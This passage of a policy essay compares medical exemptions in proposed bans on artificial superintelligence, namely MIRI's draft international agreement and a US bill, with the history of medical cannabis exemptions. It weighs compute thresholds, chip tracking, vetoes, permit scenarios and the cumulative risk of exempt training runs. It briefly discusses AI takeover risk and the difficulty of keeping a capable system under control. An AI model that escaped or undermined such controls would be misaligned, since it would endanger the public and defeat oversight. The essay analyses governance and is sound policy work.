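The American bill would make this problem more acute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If the magazine is right, exempting the general models that hospitals use would allow the kind of system the bill is meant to ban.

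Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. Exempt models might therefore grow for years without doing harm, until one did enormous harm. The harms of cannabis rise more gradually with the number of users.

### Who can change the rule

Voters legalized recreational cannabis in most of the states that allow it, but nobody could put MIRI's agreement to a popular vote. Only the Executive Council could amend it, and only by consensus. Other countries could send recommendations, but the council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures."

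That is a fair claim about amendments, but exemptions do not need a consensus vote. Under such rules, governments would find the ban hard to weaken openly but fairly easy to add exceptions to. Many states similarly added qualifying medical conditions to their cannabis exemptions for years before they repealed anything.

The pressure would come mostly through national politics. Patients in the United States could lobby the president, who would have the power to seek exemptions in the technical body and to withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, so a government under pressure would probably ask for a wider medical exemption first.

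Congress could change the American bill by an ordinary vote, and the new secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year, so companies could lobby over each adjustment. Congress could also protect medical AI with a budget rider, as it did with medical cannabis, without changing the ban's wording.

### Supply and enforcement

People can grow cannabis in a closet from a few seeds, but large AI models need chips that Scher roughly estimates come from about three factories. MIRI's draft would track new chips from those factories and require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take about ten years on 16 H100s.

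The supply of finished models is much harder to control. A model's weights are a file, so a stolen or published medical model could spread faster than cannabis. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could not stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting hospitals use an exempt model only through a connection to a monitored facility, but the draft clause does not require this.

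The draft's research restrictions are meant to keep better algorithms from weakening control over chips, but Scher calls the difficulty of checking such research one of the plan's weak points. He also expects small data centers to be much harder to find than big ones.

Cannabis exemptions survived partly because federal agents could not replace the state and local police who made nearly all the arrests. A federal AI ban would depend less on local police because its main targets would be a few companies with enormous buildings. Under the American bill, individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorization to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Executives facing these penalties would be easier to deter than millions of cannabis users.

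An international ban would also divide enforcement, because each country would police its own developers. A government could protect a favored company much as Colorado protected its dispensaries. But the United States and China would each have a strong reason to watch the other's laboratories, while hardly anyone outside Colorado had reason to fear its dispensaries. The draft gives both countries all the information the technical body collects. Their rivalry would be a better safeguard than any that cannabis prohibition had, unless both governments wanted larger exemptions.

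### What a good safety record would prove

Medical cannabis gave voters some real evidence about recreational cannabis, because the drug was the same and many of the users were probably similar.

A good record among exempt AI models would be much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that current systems could not take over even if they tried, so their behavior cannot show what a system with that ability would do. Researchers who thought they had made such a system safe would have only one chance to find out whether they were right, because a failure could not be undone.

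There would also be few cases. If 20 exempt runs finished without a serious incident, the usual statistical test could rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above about 14 percent per run. That limit would apply to the next run only if it were just like the first 20, and a larger, more general run would not be. With 100,000 patients, a similar calculation gives a far tighter limit on common harms.

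The record might still persuade people. A health minister who could name 20 safe models and two new cancer drugs would have a much simpler case than a critic who had to explain why those models proved little.

### A developer applies twice

Suppose the rules in MIRI's November 2025 draft were in force, and a company wanted to train a model to design cancer drugs using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the draft's limit. The training would take about two months on a thousand H100 chips running at full speed.

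The draft has no application procedure, so the company would presumably apply through its own government, which could refuse to forward the request. The technical body could refuse the exemption, the Director-General could decline to call the run safe, and the United States or China could veto it. If the project needed new training methods that would also improve general AI, the body's research division could separately block those methods.

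At this stage, officials would face the same kind of pressure that state health officials felt at hearings on new qualifying conditions for medical cannabis. The company could bring cancer patients and their doctors. Opponents could describe only a small chance of a disaster that had never happened, from a model with little ability outside chemistry. A veto would also cause diplomatic friction, because American patients could blame Beijing for it, or Chinese patients could blame Washington. The officials would probably approve the run, and that might well be the right decision.

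Once the run was approved, the draft would no longer presume that it aimed at superintelligence. Other countries would then have to rely on the technical body's oversight instead of sanctions or force, and the clause provides for that oversight without describing it. For smaller runs, the draft lets the body inspect partly trained versions of a model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. The permit for a large medical run should include the same powers, but the clause leaves this to the officials who write the permit.

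The company could then adapt the finished model. Further training above 10^23 FLOP, or 2 percent of the original run, would need another exemption. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, so on a literal reading the company could retrain its medical model for another purpose without telling anyone. A run that small probably could not turn a pure chemistry model into a general assistant, but it could do much more with a model that had also learned from ordinary text.

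Two years later, the first model has led to two promising drugs, and the company returns to ask for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much as before. The new model would read medical papers and patient records, reason about treatments, plan experiments and direct laboratory robots. The company calls it a medical model, and its purpose is medical.

The research rules provide the strongest ground for refusal, because they protect medical research only if it does not advance general cognitive abilities, and this model would need those abilities. But the research division can change its categories, and researchers can ask it to. A "clinical reasoning" category could then play the same role as severe pain on Colorado's list, because it names a real medical need and is broad enough to admit almost anything.

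The Director-General would also find it harder to say no. The company has a clean record, trained staff and patients waiting for results. Its investors have paid for a laboratory that needs another project, much as Minnesota's two cannabis suppliers needed more patients to cover their costs. The Director-General would have to explain why a developer that had been safe once was not safe now. The true answer is that nobody can predict what the larger model will do, but that would sound like a lack of evidence.

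The vetoes would be the best remaining protection. If the company were American, China would have good reason to fear that a general model built for medicine would give the United States an advantage. China might refuse, or it might agree on condition that a Chinese company got a permit of the same size, which would turn one approval into two. Nothing in the states' experience with cannabis closely resembles this bargain. MIRI's September 2025 draft, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has no vetoes, so the company's government would instead need the votes of nine other countries if the whole council voted.

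The second run would also be more powerful than its size suggests if algorithms kept improving. At the historical rate of a threefold gain each year, 2 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve after two years what took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, and the technical body is supposed to test new models to check whether the restrictions are working.

Under the American bill, the same company would need no medical exemption for its first run, which is half the 10^25 threshold and so would not count as an advanced system on size alone. The second run, at twice the threshold, would have to wait until the pause ended and would then need federal authorization. The company would probably ask the secretary to raise the threshold.

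### The case for a medical exemption

An AI ban without a medical exemption would give its opponents their most sympathetic argument. The history of American cannabis policy supports this concern, though not conclusively, because patients turned to ballot initiatives after federal officials had refused them other routes. Kevin Zeese, who favored legalization, had feared that medical access would weaken the campaign against prohibition. Supporters of an AI ban might hope that a medical exemption would weaken opposition to the ban in the same way.

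Medicine is already part of the argument over AI. The Townhall column welcomed outside safety evaluators and opposed a race toward AI that improves itself, but called for developers to devote at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving users. It also urged President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science, toward curing cancer before his term ends. A defender of a ban could tell a reader who agrees with the column how a cancer project would get its permit if the ban had an exemption, but would otherwise have to say that patients must wait, perhaps for decades.

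An exemption could also encourage other countries to join a ban. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to nuclear power, which Scher describes as compensation. Scher and colleagues likewise want to encourage countries to join their agreement by giving them access to AI chips for permitted uses. Access to new medical models would presumably help too, especially in countries that have no hope of building superintelligence themselves and would lose little else by joining.

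Some permit holders might defend the ban, as many of California's medical growers opposed Proposition 19. A drug company with one of a few permits for large training runs would have a similar interest in keeping general AI companies out of its market. This is also an inference from cannabis, and it depends on permits staying scarce.

Finally, the exemption could save lives, because a large biology model may help find treatments that smaller ones would miss. In that case, refusing to train it would lead to deaths that those treatments could have prevented, even if the refusal also made the world safer.

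### The case against one

Cannabis prohibition could withstand individual mistakes. If a doctor approved a healthy man who had invented a backache, the result was one more person smoking legally. Officials also had sixteen years between Proposition 215 and the first recreational laws to notice such problems and correct some of them, whereas a single serious mistake might be enough to make an AI ban fail.

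Scher and colleagues support the premise of this argument. They note that the nuclear treaty usually gets credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them anyway. They consider one unauthorized superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. But they included a medical exemption, so the conclusion that a ban cannot safely include one goes beyond what they argue. Miotti's 2023 treaty, which allows no exceptions to its compute limit, comes closest to that position.

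Small risks also add up. Suppose each exempt run had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a system that nobody could control. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one such system would be about 9.5 percent, close to the 10 percent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The one-in-1,000 figure is only illustrative. The true risk may be far lower for a protein model, but nobody knows what it is for a general model, and a widening exemption would include more general models over time.

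Patients would also lose less from a strict ban than people might expect, because MIRI's draft would let them keep the medical AI they already had. An exemption would matter only for the largest new training runs. On this view, by granting one, governments would be accepting the greatest danger for a modest additional benefit.

A narrow exemption also might not satisfy the people asking for one. The Townhall column presents superintelligence itself as the means of curing disease, so its author might see a permit for protein models as a poor substitute. Medical cannabis exemptions gave cancer patients the drug they wanted, but no version of the AI ban can allow superintelligence, even for patients who hope it will cure them.

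Exempt projects would also make the ban easier to break. They would maintain large clusters of chips and employ people who know how to train large models. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit chip production but allows for "modest expansion for approved applications," so each medical approval could become a reason to build more chips. If the agreement collapsed, a country with a large medical AI program could build a dangerous system sooner than a country without one.

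### Where a limit might hold

The case for exempting specialized models seems stronger than the case against, because they could help patients and are unlikely to become superintelligence. The opposite seems true of general models, because a medical purpose does not make them safer. A workable exemption would therefore have to allow a company's protein-design model but not the general model it wants to build next.

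Kilmer criticized the American cannabis debate for treating prohibition and a for-profit market as the only choices. Governments could apply his point to AI by training exempt models in a public laboratory with no investors and no need to start a larger project every two years. Scientists there would still want better models, but they would have less money for lobbying.

An AI exemption could also borrow from the low-THC laws, whose limits on the product held up better than their lists of illnesses. It could set a single size limit for all medical training runs and allow training only on biological data, whatever disease the developer hoped to treat. Officials would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and developers would complain each time that the change hurt patients. The limit might not last, since several states eventually replaced their low-THC laws with much broader ones.
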